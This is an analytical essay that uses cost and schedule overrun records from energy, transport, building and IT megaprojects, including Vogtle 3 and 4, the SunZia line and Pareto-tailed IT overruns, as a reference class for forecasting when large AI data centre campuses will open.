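# Megaproject cost and schedule overruns as a reference class for AI infrastructure

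## What an overrun is, and what an AI campus needs

A megaproject costs roughly a billion dollars or more, usually takes years and involves many parties. Megaprojects have a poor record of meeting their plans. Flyvbjerg (2013), in *Survival of the Un-fittest*, reviewed 258 transport projects in 20 countries and found that nine out of ten cost more than the estimate used in deciding to build them. The average overrun varies considerably by project type, and a small minority of projects, notably in IT, go so far over budget that an average describes them poorly.

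Technology companies are now building megaprojects for artificial intelligence. Some are AI campuses, which are single sites with one or more data centre buildings used mainly to run AI chips. Others are fabs, the factories that make the chips. Investors, electricity utilities and forecasters of AI progress plan around the opening dates the companies announce. Are those dates realistic if past large projects ran late?

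Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracks AI data centres through satellite images and permits. The largest it knew of at the end of November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with 1,246 megawatts for its computers. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists five campuses that should reach between 1,531 and 2,263 megawatts in 2027 or 2028, the largest of them Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin. At the $38 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes, those five would cost about $345 billion when complete, part of which their owners have already spent. US investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking was 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

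Forecasts of AI progress depend on when this capacity arrives, because developers have so far made models more capable partly by using more computing power (compute) to train, test and run them. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If every leading site slipped by a year, the largest site at any given date would have only about 30% of the capacity that this trend predicts. A delay at one campus would matter far less, because several sites have held the record in turn.

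### The outside view

A planner who takes the inside view forecasts how long a project will take by estimating each piece and adding up the estimates. A planner who takes the outside view asks how long projects of this kind usually take. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, argued that people rely on the inside view even after missing many deadlines, and that it makes them underestimate the time needed. They named this error the planning fallacy.

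*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells Kahneman's story about a team he was on that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. Each member wrote down how long the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had needed from the same stage. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later. A data set of finished projects leaves out abandoned ones like that 40%, so a forecast based on it only estimates how late a campus will be if it opens.

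Reference class forecasting turns the outside view into a procedure. The forecaster chooses a reference class of similar past projects, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and places the planned project in that distribution. Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi did this for the UK Department for Transport in 2004. Their class for roads held 172 finished projects, of which 40% had overrun by no more than 10%, and 80% by no more than 32%. Suppose planners estimate that a new motorway will cost £100 million and will accept a 20% risk of going over budget. Since 80% of past roads stayed within a 32% overrun, the planners should budget £132 million. If they will accept a 50% risk, the uplift is 15% and the budget is £115 million. The calculation uses no information about soil, steel or contractors. The same steps work for schedules.

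*Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) warns that adjusting the forecast afterwards can let the original bias back in, and allows adjustments only on strong evidence. Forecasters would therefore need strong evidence to adjust for better managers than past projects had, though some projects do have them.

Choosing the class is the hard part. Kahneman and Tversky noted that a broad class gives better statistics but mixes unlike things, while a narrow one may hold too few cases. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for an inquiry into a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, gives 20 to 30 projects as the usual minimum. Too few multi-gigawatt AI campuses have been finished to meet that minimum. In Epoch's November 2026 figures, only two sites had passed even one gigawatt of IT power. So a forecaster has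 to use a class of other projects, such as power plants, IT systems, fabs or smaller data centres.

Kahneman and Tversky gave a reason to think that overrun records can be borrowed from projects in other technologies. Such projects are hard to compare by absolute cost but easier to compare by percentage overrun, because the percentage reflects how realistic the planning was, and the causes of unrealistic planning are much the same everywhere. Mariani, Cellerino and colleagues, in *The C-BA method*, collect critics' objections, among them that reference class forecasting performs worse than every rival way of setting a contingency when the class is not specific enough, and that experts can carry their bias into the choice of class. Flyvbjerg concedes that unfamiliar technology makes the choice harder, though he thinks most projects are new only to the organisation building them. AI campuses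 fall somewhere in between, since their substations and gas turbines are old technology with long records, but their computer halls are newer and lack such records.

### Overruns and baselines

An overrun is the gap between an outcome and an earlier estimate. That earlier estimate, fixed at a stated decision point, is the baseline.

Cost overrun = (actual cost − baseline cost) / baseline cost × 100%

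Schedule overrun = (actual duration − baseline duration) / baseline duration × 100%

Researchers normally measure costs in constant prices, so that general inflation does not count as an overrun. The formulas are simple, and most of the difficulty is in choosing the baseline. Suppose the owner of a campus announces in January 2025 that it will open in January 2027. By the time the board approves the money in January 2026, the opening date has moved to January 2028. In January 2028 the owner publishes a revised plan to open in January 2029, and the campus opens on that schedule.

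| Baseline | Fixed in | Promised opening | Delay | Schedule overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First announcement | January 2025 | January 2027 | 24 months | (48 − 24) / 24 = 100% |
| Investment decision | January 2026 | January 2028 | 12 months | (36 − 24) / 24 = 50% |
| Last revised plan | January 2028 | January 2029 | none | (12 − 12) / 12 = 0% |

Every row is correct, so an owner who says the campus opened on schedule and a critic who says it opened two years late would both be telling the truth.

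Researchers usually measure overruns against the estimate at the decision to build. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) accept that later estimates are more accurate, but they use the earlier one because they want to know how good the information was when someone acted on it. Managers tend to dislike this baseline. When Flyvbjerg, Bruzelius and Rothengatter (2003) published overruns for the Great Belt and Øresund links, two sea crossings in Scandinavia, in *Megaprojects and Risk*, the management objected that the baseline should be a later budget that included design changes approved by politicians. A later budget is a reasonable baseline for judging the managers, but it doesn't help someone who has only the original plan and wants to know what will happen.

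The size of an overrun depends heavily on which estimate is the baseline, as Dutch data show. *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Cantarelli, Molin and colleagues, 2012) gives figures by phase for 37 projects. Estimated costs rose by 19.7% on average between the formal decision and the start of construction, but from then to opening, costs came in 4.5% below the estimate. Measured only from the start of construction, Dutch projects would therefore appear to come in under budget. Estimates had also grown by an average of 63.4% between the first estimate and the formal decision.

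A press release for an AI campus can come well before the investment decision, and overrun statistics that start from the decision to build will then understate the likely slip. Flyvbjerg describes how the engineering firm Arup met the same problem in 2004, when it applied the UK uplifts to a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter expected the line to cost about £320 million. Arup calculated that an 80% chance of staying within budget required £400 million, and added that even this was probably low, because the uplifts assume a finished business case and the tram did not yet have an outline of one.

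The definition of completion can also vary. Epoch AI found in compiling its construction timelines that some companies count a site as operational when it first draws power, and others when the computers come online. Large campuses also open in stages, so "open" may mean one building out of eight. Comparisons between projects need to use the same definitions throughout, which is the first item of good practice in *Five things you should know about cost overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and Budzier, 2018).

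### What has to be ready

OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, gives an idea of what goes into one of these sites. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts its cost at $32 billion and its construction time at around two years. The site covers 875 acres, and about 3,000 people were working there in July 2025. Before a campus like this can do useful work, the owner needs all of the following:

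- **Land and permits.** Local authorities typically require building, water and air quality permits. The air permits cover diesel backup generators, and gas turbines where the site has them.
- **The building shell.** Satellites can see this part best, from land clearing to the finished roof.
- **Cooling.** A current rack of 72 AI chips draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary data centre rack, which is too much heat for fans and air conditioning. Liquid runs through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to water, and chillers or cooling towers outside the building get rid of it.
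- **Power.** The electricity comes through a substation from the grid, from generators on the site, or from both. The plan at Abilene was to start on on-site gas and add a grid connection later.
- **Chips and networking.** Crews install the racks and connect them to one another, so that thousands of chips can work on the same job.

By default, Epoch allows 150 days between a finished roof and first operation for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. If the cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, it estimates a later start. A finished building can therefore stand idle until energization, when it first receives the power it needs to operate.

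A campus with only four of the five items does no useful work, and the inside view predictably underestimates the risk that one will be late. Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that strikes, late materials and bad weather may each be unlikely while the chance of at least one is substantial. If each of the five items independently has a 90% chance of being ready on time, the chance that all five are ready is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Real delays are often linked, since a late permit can hold up both the shell and the substation. If each item still has a 90% chance, such links raise the chance that all five are ready, but never above 90%.

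Epoch's $38 billion per gigawatt consists of $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. A 50% cost overrun on the construction part would add $6 billion, or about 16% of the total. A schedule overrun is probably more serious for an AI campus, because a missing grid connection can leave $26 billion of equipment per gigawatt idle.

One more distinction is necessary before comparing any promise with any result. IT power is the electricity available to the computers. Facility power is the larger total that includes cooling and losses. Epoch converts one into the other with a ratio, the peak power usage effectiveness (peak PUE):

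Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Epoch's default ratio of facility power to IT power is 1.2 for hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. Across the 99 sites in its November 2026 figures, 15.7 gigawatts of IT power corresponded to 20.4 gigawatts of facility power, a ratio of 1.3. It is not always clear which measure an announcement uses. Abilene had 824 megawatts of IT power in those figures, or about 1,150 megawatts of facility power at a ratio of 1.4, so it exceeded a gigawatt only in facility power. At that ratio, comparing a promise in facility power with an estimate of IT power would show a shortfall of nearly 30% at a site that had delivered in full. The estimates are also rough. Epoch expects about 80% of its IT power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

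## Overrun records for power plants, transmission lines and other construction

An AI campus needs a substation, a grid connection, several large buildings and often its own gas turbines. Companies have built all of these many times. Researchers have recorded how well those projects kept to their budgets and, though less often, how well they kept to their schedules.

### Cost overruns in energy projects

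In March 2025, Benjamin Sovacool and Hanee Ryu of Boston University published a study comparing the expected construction costs and times of 662 energy projects with the actual figures. The projects come from 83 countries and date from 1936 to 2024. Hurley, in the university's announcement, lists ten types, including nuclear reactors, dams, wind and solar farms, transmission lines, and plants that burn coal, oil or gas. According to pv magazine, the study included power plants with more than 1 megawatt of capacity and transmission lines longer than 10 kilometres. Because projects this small qualified, the results describe energy construction in general, not only megaprojects.

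More than 60% of the projects went over budget. The average project cost 40.6% more than planned and took almost two years longer. Power Magazine's *Beyond Traditional Controls* also gives totals of $812 billion budgeted and $1,358 billion spent, an overrun of 67%. This is higher than the average per project because the average counts a small solar farm as much as a nuclear plant, while the total gives more weight to expensive projects. Expensive projects must therefore have had larger percentage overruns.

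Much of this overrun comes from nuclear power, where the average plant cost $1.56 billion, or 102.5%, more than planned. Average overruns were 36.7% for hydroelectric projects, 9.7% for fossil-fuel plants and 5.2% for wind farms. Solar farms averaged 2.2% under budget and transmission lines 3.6% under.

The figure for fossil-fuel plants pools coal, oil and gas, so it is only a rough guide to the gas plants that some AI campuses are building. Hurley singles out gas, hydrogen and carbon capture projects for significant overruns in both time and cost. But hydrogen projects averaged only 6.4% over budget, slightly more than the wind farms that Hurley praises. If hydrogen is much riskier than wind, the difference must be in the delays or the spread of results, because their average cost overruns are similar.

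The averages also depend on which projects the researchers happened to find. *Risk, innovation, electricity infrastructure and construction cost overruns*, by Sovacool, Gilbert and Nugent, covered 401 electricity projects in 57 countries, with an average overrun of 66%, according to Grist. If the new data set includes all 401 projects unchanged, the 261 added projects must have averaged overruns of less than 2% to bring the overall average down to 40.6%. The overall average is therefore of little use for planning a particular project, and the figures by type are better.

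Sovacool and Ryu also found that costs rose more sharply above a capacity of 1,561 megawatts. That threshold may not apply to a campus that will draw two gigawatts, because the earlier study suggests that size has different effects in different technologies. Larger dams overran more, and nuclear plants overran at every size, but larger fossil-fuel plants, wind farms, solar farms and transmission lines had fewer overruns than smaller ones. Since the dams in that study averaged 1,865 megawatts and the wind farms 35, a threshold estimated across all types may partly reflect the difference between dams and reactors and everything else. A campus also consumes power instead of generating it, and it can add capacity one building at a time.

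Regional differences need the same caution. Power Magazine reports that cost growth was 74% higher in North America than in sub-Saharan Africa, and suggests that layers of regulation may be responsible. North America was also the worst region in the earlier study, but mainly because it had so many nuclear plants, and without them it did about as well as other regions or better. For dams, the regional difference is reversed. *Should we build more large dams?* (2014) reports that 40 large dams in North America overran by 11% on average, and dams elsewhere by 104%.

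### Flyvbjerg's database

Flyvbjerg's collection began with the 258 transport projects behind his 2002 paper. *For lidt ”skin in the game” i offentlige megaprojekter* (Jakobsen and Mortensen, 2026), an interview with him in a Danish journal, reports that it has grown to more than 23,000 projects worldwide. The collection records costs, schedules and benefits, such as passengers carried or power generated, though many projects are missing some of these data.

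The best-known statistic from Flyvbjerg's database is that only 8.5% of projects meet both their budget and their schedule. It comes from his 2023 book *How Big Things Get Done*, which Friedemann's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy* quotes at length. The figure covers everything from the Olympics to software. Oxford Global Projects, the consultancy Flyvbjerg co-founded, breaks down an earlier version of the database by project type. Of its 11,123 projects, 5,689 were IT projects and only 889 were energy projects. The figures for each type are therefore more relevant to a forecaster interested in substations.

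Flyvbjerg measures the book's cost overruns against the final business case at the investment decision, with inflation removed. He calls the results conservative because earlier baselines would give much larger overruns.

The table below compares the consultancy's figures with those from Boston University. The schedule figure for buildings comes from *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research*, in which De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021) checked the consultancy's work for the UK Department for Transport. The other schedule figures come from the *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project*, by Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier.

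| Project type | Mean cost overrun (Oxford Global Projects) | Share of projects 50% or more over budget | Mean cost overrun (Boston University) | Mean schedule overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 117% | 53% | 102.5% | 65% |
| Dams | 90% | 36% | 36.7% | 42% |
| Buildings | 51% | 25% | not covered | 32% |
| Fossil-fuel plants | 13% | 14% | 9.7% | 36% |
| Transmission | 8% | 4% | −3.6% | 8% |
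| Wind power | 8% | 0% | 5.2% | 22% |
| Solar power | 1% | 3% | −2.2% | 0% |

The two sources rank the energy projects in the same order, except for solar and transmission, which are close. Their figures for dams differ widely. A few extreme cases can explain a gap of that size. Among the 269 dams with cost data in the Muskrat Falls report, the mean overrun was 96%, but the median was 32%. Without the worst case, the Višegrad dam in Bosnia at 5,142%, the mean would be about 77%. The median is more useful to a planner who wants to know what usually happens. An investor who has to pay for any overrun needs the mean, though adding or removing a single dam can change it a good deal.

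The buildings row is relevant to AI because every campus has large buildings, but it may be too pessimistic. De Reyck and colleagues note that the 149 buildings in the Department for Transport's data set were more complex than typical residential ones. The consultancy's list has a separate row for museums, with an average overrun of 53%. A data centre shell is simpler than a museum, and a campus often repeats the same design several times. The machinery inside is more complex, and no row in the table covers liquid cooling for tens of thousands of chips.

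### How late the projects were

Schedule figures are much scarcer than cost figures. The consultancy's list of 17 project types has no schedule figures. Flyvbjerg and Budzier had cost data for 531 mining, oil and gas projects, but too few had schedule data for an overall analysis. The published accounts of the Boston University study give percentage schedule overruns for nuclear plants (64%) and geothermal plants (58.8%), and mostly give months or descriptions for the rest. Nuclear plants were 35 months late on average, and hydroelectric projects 27 months.

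This scarcity is unfortunate, since a type of project can have a good record on cost and a poor one on time. Fossil-fuel plants are the clearest example. In the Muskrat Falls report, 59% of them went over budget and 76% finished late, and the average schedule overrun across the whole group was 36%. At that rate, a gas plant scheduled to take 24 months would take almost 33. An AI developer might be willing to pay 13% more for a gas plant, but a nine-month delay with the chips already on site could cost far more than that.

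Transmission lines did much better by comparison. Only 12% of them finished late, and the average schedule overrun was 8%. If the other lines all finished exactly on time, the late ones overran their schedules by about 67% on average, and by more if some of the others were early. The sample was 50 lines, so this estimate may rest on about six cases. Still, a campus owner who adds 8%, or about two months, to a two-year schedule has misunderstood the risk. The line will most likely be on time, but there is perhaps a one in eight chance that it will be more than a year late.

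The largest schedule overruns seem to be smaller than the largest cost overruns, at least for dams. In the Muskrat Falls data, schedule overruns ranged from −29% to 402%, and cost overruns from −47% to 5,142%. Of the dams, 10% were outliers on cost and 6% on schedule, but only 2% on both. So it would be wrong to estimate delays by assuming that they grow in step with costs.

Percentages may also be the wrong way to apply these delays to AI campuses. The average dam took 100 months to build, including 27 months of delay, while developers plan to build AI campuses in about two years. Percentages transfer well if delay grows in proportion to a project's length. But a missing transformer can take as long to arrive on a short project as on a long one, and a percentage taken from slow projects would then be too low for a fast one.

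### Vogtle 3 and 4

The two newest reactors at the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia show how such an overrun develops from year to year. Georgia's utility regulator approved them in March 2009, when the owners, led by Georgia Power, expected the pair to cost about $14 billion. The owners then moved the opening dates repeatedly.

| Date of forecast | Unit 3 expected | Unit 4 expected |
|---|---|---|
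| March 2009 | April 2016 | April 2017 |
| Early 2013 | Late 2017 | Late 2018 |
| January 2015 | Mid-2019 | Mid-2020 |
| December 2017 | November 2021 | November 2022 |
| Actual opening | July 2023 | April 2024 |

Measured from the 2009 approval, Vogtle Unit 3 had a schedule overrun of just over 100% and Unit 4 of nearly 90%. The final cost was roughly $35 billion, according to a 2024 Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysis cited by Power Magazine. That is 150% above the first estimate before adjusting for inflation, and somewhat less after. Vogtle therefore did worse than the average nuclear project, but it was not an extreme outlier. About half of nuclear projects go at least 50% over budget, and the average overrun among those is 205%.

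Several causes reinforced one another. Westinghouse had not finished the detailed design of the reactors when construction began. No American company had recently built a reactor from scratch, and the AP1000 was a new model. Factories delivered prefabricated sections late and with defects. Westinghouse had agreed to bear much of the cost risk, and its losses helped drive it into bankruptcy in March 2017. Georgia Power's sister company then took over management of the site. Crews later had to redo electrical work on Unit 3, and the pandemic reduced the workforce.

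The forecast of December 2017 is perhaps the most instructive, because it suggests that revised dates for a troubled project also deserve some scepticism. By then the owners had almost nine years of experience with the project, the bankruptcy was behind them, and they had good reason to be careful. They expected Unit 3 to need another 47 months. It needed 67, which was 43% longer than forecast.

Few of these causes are specific to nuclear power. The developer of an AI campus can also start building before the design is finished or depend on one weak supplier. But Vogtle produced no electricity until an entire reactor was complete and licensed, whereas a campus can open its first building while later ones are under construction. A campus developer also builds many similar halls and can improve with practice. The MIT analysts thought that even reactors could benefit from repetition. They put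 Vogtle's cost at about $15,000 per kilowatt and projected that the next two AP1000s, which nobody has built yet, could cost between $8,300 and $10,375 per kilowatt.

### Transmission lines before construction starts

The good record of transmission lines covers only the period after the decision to build. By then the developer usually has most of the permits and land, and has agreed on the route with the authorities. The remaining work is repetitive and uses standard parts, and crews are good at it. Reaching the decision to build can take much longer than construction.

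SunZia is a 550-mile line meant to carry wind power from central New Mexico to Arizona. Its developers applied to the federal Bureau of Land Management for a right of way in 2008. The bureau approved a route in January 2015, but New Mexico's utility regulator rejected the plans in 2018. The military also objected to a route near the White Sands Missile Range. The developers proposed a different route, which the bureau approved in May 2023. Pattern Energy, which had bought the project in the meantime, started construction that September and completed the financing in December. It planned to open the line in 2026.

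The line thus took 15 years to reach construction, which was supposed to take about three more. If it had then opened a year late, a researcher measuring from the start of construction would record a schedule overrun of about 33%, while one measuring from the original application would record a total duration of 19 years. If it opened on time, its database entry would show no overrun.

SunZia is an unusually long and contested line, but other developers have also waited years. New solar and wind projects wait five years or more for a grid connection, up from two years in 2008, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures cited by Power Magazine. American companies completed only 322 miles of high-voltage lines of 345 kilovolts or more in 2024, against a federal target of 5,000 miles a year. Researchers at Resources for the Future, a think tank, found that nearly a third of solar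 projects and half of wind projects face lawsuits after completing a federal environmental review, and that the lawsuits add 4.2 years on average.

An AI campus owner has to know whether the investment decision on a power line has been made. If the utility has its permits and has ordered the equipment, the 8% average is a sensible starting point, though there is a small risk of a very long delay. If the utility has only agreed to study a connection, the 8% doesn't cover the years before construction, and the owner's announced opening date may assume that those years go to plan. Some AI developers have tried to avoid the uncertain wait for a connection by installing gas turbines on site, in which case the schedule record of fossil-fuel plants applies instead.

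### The dispute over the data

The fiercest public argument about the reliability of these percentages is over Flyvbjerg's transport data. In *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018) disputed both his 2002 paper's explanation of why costs rise and its overrun figures. They argued that the choice of baseline could inflate the overruns and that the sample was unrepresentative. They also accused Flyvbjerg's team of picking convenient cases and relying too much on data that other people had collected, and they wanted the data made public so that others could check the results.

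Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied the same year that the right baseline depends on the question. They argued that the budget at contract signing, which Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui preferred, suits a study of contractors, while the budget at approval suits a study of decisions. This answer is convincing, and a campus investor is in much the same position as the people who approve a project. The critics are right, however, that no international rule determines how complete a design must be at the decision to build, as Flyvbjerg's team concedes. Two projects with the same nominal baseline may therefore have had estimates of very different quality.

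The reply answered the charge of mixed baselines by making the same charge against Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui. They had cited five studies of American highways with smaller overruns. All five measured overruns against contract budgets, and the average project in each cost between about $1 million and $5 million, compared with $349 million in Flyvbjerg's sample. They had also cited an Australian study by the Grattan Institute, whose researchers lacked data on early costs for 68% of their projects and assumed that none of those had overrun early on. In a smaller set of 51 projects that the researchers had collected by hand, 65% went over budget and the average overrun was 52%. Love's own earlier work on 58 Australian transport projects had found overruns in 55 of them.

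The argument about selection is less one-sided. Flyvbjerg's team includes every project whose data it considers valid and reliable. That rule answers the accusation of cherry-picking, but it doesn't make the sample representative. According to the reply, the critics gave no evidence for the accusation. The team admits the sample isn't representative and argues that the true overruns are probably larger than the recorded ones, partly because well-run projects keep better records and managers of bad ones have reasons to hide theirs.

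This is a plausible argument about the direction of the bias, but it doesn't measure the bias. Failure can also generate records. The Muskrat Falls dam got a public inquiry, with an expert report on overruns, because the project had gone wrong, and few governments hold inquiries into dams that opened on time. The team also remarks that any sample size is enough once a result is statistically significant, but significance deals with chance variation in a sample. A biased sample can still give highly significant results that are wrong for the population.

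A second exchange followed in 2019. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, again called the data and conclusions methodological artifacts. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2019), in *On de-bunking “Fake News” in the post-truth era*, answered that their critics had corrected one of 14 alleged statistical errors without saying so and ignored the other 13. Outsiders most needed access to the projects, and neither exchange provided it.

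Flyvbjerg's team agrees that open data would be better, but says that the organisations supplying the figures often insist on confidentiality. De Reyck and colleagues, who reviewed the consultancy's analysis for the UK government, judged it rigorous and its findings well supported, but could not repeat it because the data were confidential. They recommended testing the forecasts on projects that had not been used to make them. They were surprised that the median overrun stayed the same whether the consultancy measured it from an early business case or a late one, whereas the medians in their own British rail data had changed between two early stages. They suggested investigating this further.

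Because the project data are confidential, someone planning a campus has to use the reference classes the consultancy chose. With open data, a forecaster could select the gas plants that American companies built after 2000 and leave out the coal plants of the 1950s. The published averages can also change without explanation. Flyvbjerg and Budzier gave fossil-fuel plants a mean cost overrun of 31% in 2019, based on 124 projects, while the consultancy's undated brochure gives 13%.

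The Boston University data are the closest we have to an outside check. A different team assembled them, although both teams may have used some of the same published cases. The data support the ranking, with reactors and dams at the top and solar farms and transmission lines at the bottom, and nuclear schedule overruns are almost exactly the same in both datasets. They give much less support to the exact cost figures for the project types in between. For a $1 billion gas plant beside an AI campus, the expected overrun would be $97 million using the Boston average, and either $130 million or $310 million using Flyvbjerg's, depending on which of his team's documents the planner uses.

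## Extreme overruns in large IT projects

Servers and networking account for about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus, so IT projects are an obvious candidate for the reference class. That is worrying, because a minority of IT projects cost several times their budget.

*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2025) compared IT with 22 other types of project and concluded that IT costs have the fattest tail. A distribution has a fat tail when extreme outcomes are far more common than in a normal distribution.

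*Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) uses data on 11,011 projects, of which 5,360 were IT projects. The IT projects overran by 73% on average, and 18% of them went more than 50% over budget. That share was larger for fourteen of the other project types, including buildings at 28%.

IT stands out for how far over budget its worst projects went. Percival, summarising the 2025 paper in a newsletter on government IT, reports that about 41% of the IT projects went over budget, and that those exceeding their budgets by more than 50% had a mean overrun of 453%. strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* quotes a similar figure, 447%, from Flyvbjerg's 2023 book.

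The worst 18% of IT projects, with overruns of 453%, contribute 83 percentage points to the average overrun for all IT projects. Since that average is only 73%, the other projects must have averaged about 12% under budget.

### The Pareto distribution

Let X be a project's actual cost divided by its estimate, so that X = 1.5 means a 50% overrun. For projects beyond some threshold m, Flyvbjerg's team describes X with a Pareto distribution:

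P(X > x) = (m / x)^α

The tail index α measures how quickly the probability of an overrun falls as its size increases. Percival gives an index of 0.92 for IT, the only project type with an index of 1 or less.

If the threshold is 1.5 times the budget, a project that costs ten times the threshold costs 15 times its budget. The chance that a project past the threshold exceeds that amount is (1/10)², or 1%, with α = 2 and (1/10)^0.92, or 12%, with α = 0.92. The chance that it exceeds a hundred times the threshold is 0.01% with α = 2 and 1.4% with α = 0.92.

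If α is above 1, the mean of X is αm/(α − 1), which is 2m for α = 2. If α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite. Dividing the tail into bands from m to 10m, 10m to 100m, and so on shows why. Projects in the higher bands are rarer, but each one costs more. With α = 2, each band adds a tenth as much to the mean as the one before it, so the sum is finite. With α = 1, each band adds the same amount, and with α = 0.92, each adds 20% more than the last, so in both cases the sum grows without limit.

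Any real list of projects has a finite average, but that average doesn't settle down as the list gets longer. The typical largest value among n projects grows in proportion to n^(1/α), so with α = 0.92, doubling the list multiplies the largest value by about 2.1. The largest value therefore grows faster than the number of projects it is averaged over, which tends to raise the average. If 0.92 is right, the 453% would probably have been higher in a larger sample.

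Reference class forecasting still works without a mean. About 82% of the IT projects stayed within a 50% overrun, so a 50% uplift leaves about an 18% risk of exceeding the uplifted budget, whatever the tail index α is. The tail index describes how large the overruns can get in those 18% of cases, which matters to whoever has to pay for them.

### The exponents in earlier studies

The same group had been reporting this pattern for more than a decade. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) examined 1,471 projects and found an average cost overrun of 27%. One in six was a "black swan", and these had an average cost overrun of 200% and an average schedule overrun of almost 70%. The opening example is Levi Strauss, which budgeted less than $5 million for a single company-wide system. During the switchover, the company had to close its three American distribution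 centres for a week, and it took a $192.5 million charge. Much of that charge was presumably lost business, which wouldn't count as a cost overrun.

*Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2012) later covered 1,355 public-sector projects. The typical project finished on budget and took 24% longer than planned, while 18% went more than 25% over budget. These results hardly provide independent confirmation, because the two samples are probably mostly the same projects. Public agencies ran 92% of the 1,471 projects in the earlier sample, or about 1,353, and both samples came largely from US federal departments. The on-budget median may also make the agencies look better than they were. Over the previous four years they had cut the budgets of half their IT projects, by 75% on average, and a project that delivers less for less money doesn't count as an overrun.

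*Double Whammy* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013) fitted a Pareto tail to the 1,471 projects by hand and got an index of 2.1 for overruns above 48%. It also says that the expected value of these extreme projects doesn't converge, but with an index of 2.1 it does. The formula for the mean gives an average overrun of 183%, close to the 197% the paper recorded.

In *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) had cost data for 4,677 projects and reported an exponent of 2.3 for those that cost more than twice their estimate. This corresponds to a tail index of 1.3, which means a much fatter tail than the 2013 one. The two reported exponents are not directly comparable because the 2013 exponent describes the chance of exceeding x, as in the formula above, while the 2022 exponent describes the probability density. The density is the slope of the curve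 for the chance of exceeding x, with the sign reversed. It falls in proportion to 1/x^(α+1), so its exponent is one larger than the tail index α.

| Source | Projects included | Exponent as reported | Tail index | Chance of passing ten times the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013 | More than 48% over budget | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.8% |
| Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2022 | Any overrun | 3.2 (density) | 2.2 | 0.6% |
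| Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2022 | More than 2 times the budget | 2.3 (density) | 1.3 | 5% |
| Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2022 | More than about 7 times the budget | About 2 (density) | About 1 | 10% |

The three rows for 2022 come from one set of projects, and the index falls as the threshold rises. So most of the apparent disagreement between the studies comes from the different thresholds they use for the start of the tail. The index of 0.92 must also describe only the more extreme projects. If it held for every IT project that went over budget, about 69% of those projects would have gone more than 50% over. The actual share, calculated from the 18% and 41% above, is about 45%.

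### Is the average really infinite?

The claim that IT projects have no finite average overrun rests on few observations. In the 2022 data, 495 projects cost more than twice their estimate. The standard error of a tail index is roughly α/√n, or 0.06 for those 495 projects, so an index of 1.3 is safely above 1, the level it must exceed for the mean to be finite. The estimates below 1 appeared only when the team started the tail between 7.1 and 18.8 times the budget. The fitted curve implies that about 95 projects exceeded 7.1 times their budget. An index of 0.92 estimated from 95 projects has a 95% range of about 0.74 to 1.10, which allows either a finite or an infinite mean. Distinguishing 0.92 from 1 would take roughly 500 projects in the tail.

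The estimated index rose above 1 again at thresholds above 18.8. Whether the mean is infinite depends on how the curve behaves at arbitrarily large overruns, and no sample extends that far. The evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that the average is unstable and dominated by a few projects.

The largest overrun in the 2022 data was on a small job to customise workflow software, which was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000. If that job is also among the 5,360 projects of the 2025 paper, it alone adds about 29 percentage points to the 453% average, yet it has little relevance to an investor in a $32 billion campus. Tiny projects don't explain the whole tail, though. When Flyvbjerg and colleagues split their sample into three groups by estimated cost, all three had fat tails, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. One project with a final cost of $8.7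 billion accounts for about 15% of all the money spent in the sample.

Cancellation also limits how much a sponsor can lose. In 1996 the UK's Benefits Agency and Post Office Counters awarded a £1 billion contract for a system to pay welfare benefits. They abandoned the project in 1999, when it was forecast to finish three years late and 30% over budget. The 2022 sample leaves out such projects, and its compilers argue that including them would make the results worse. Including them would add to the count of failures, but it might make the tail of cost overruns thinner, because a project cancelled at 30% over budget can't go on to overrun by 300%.

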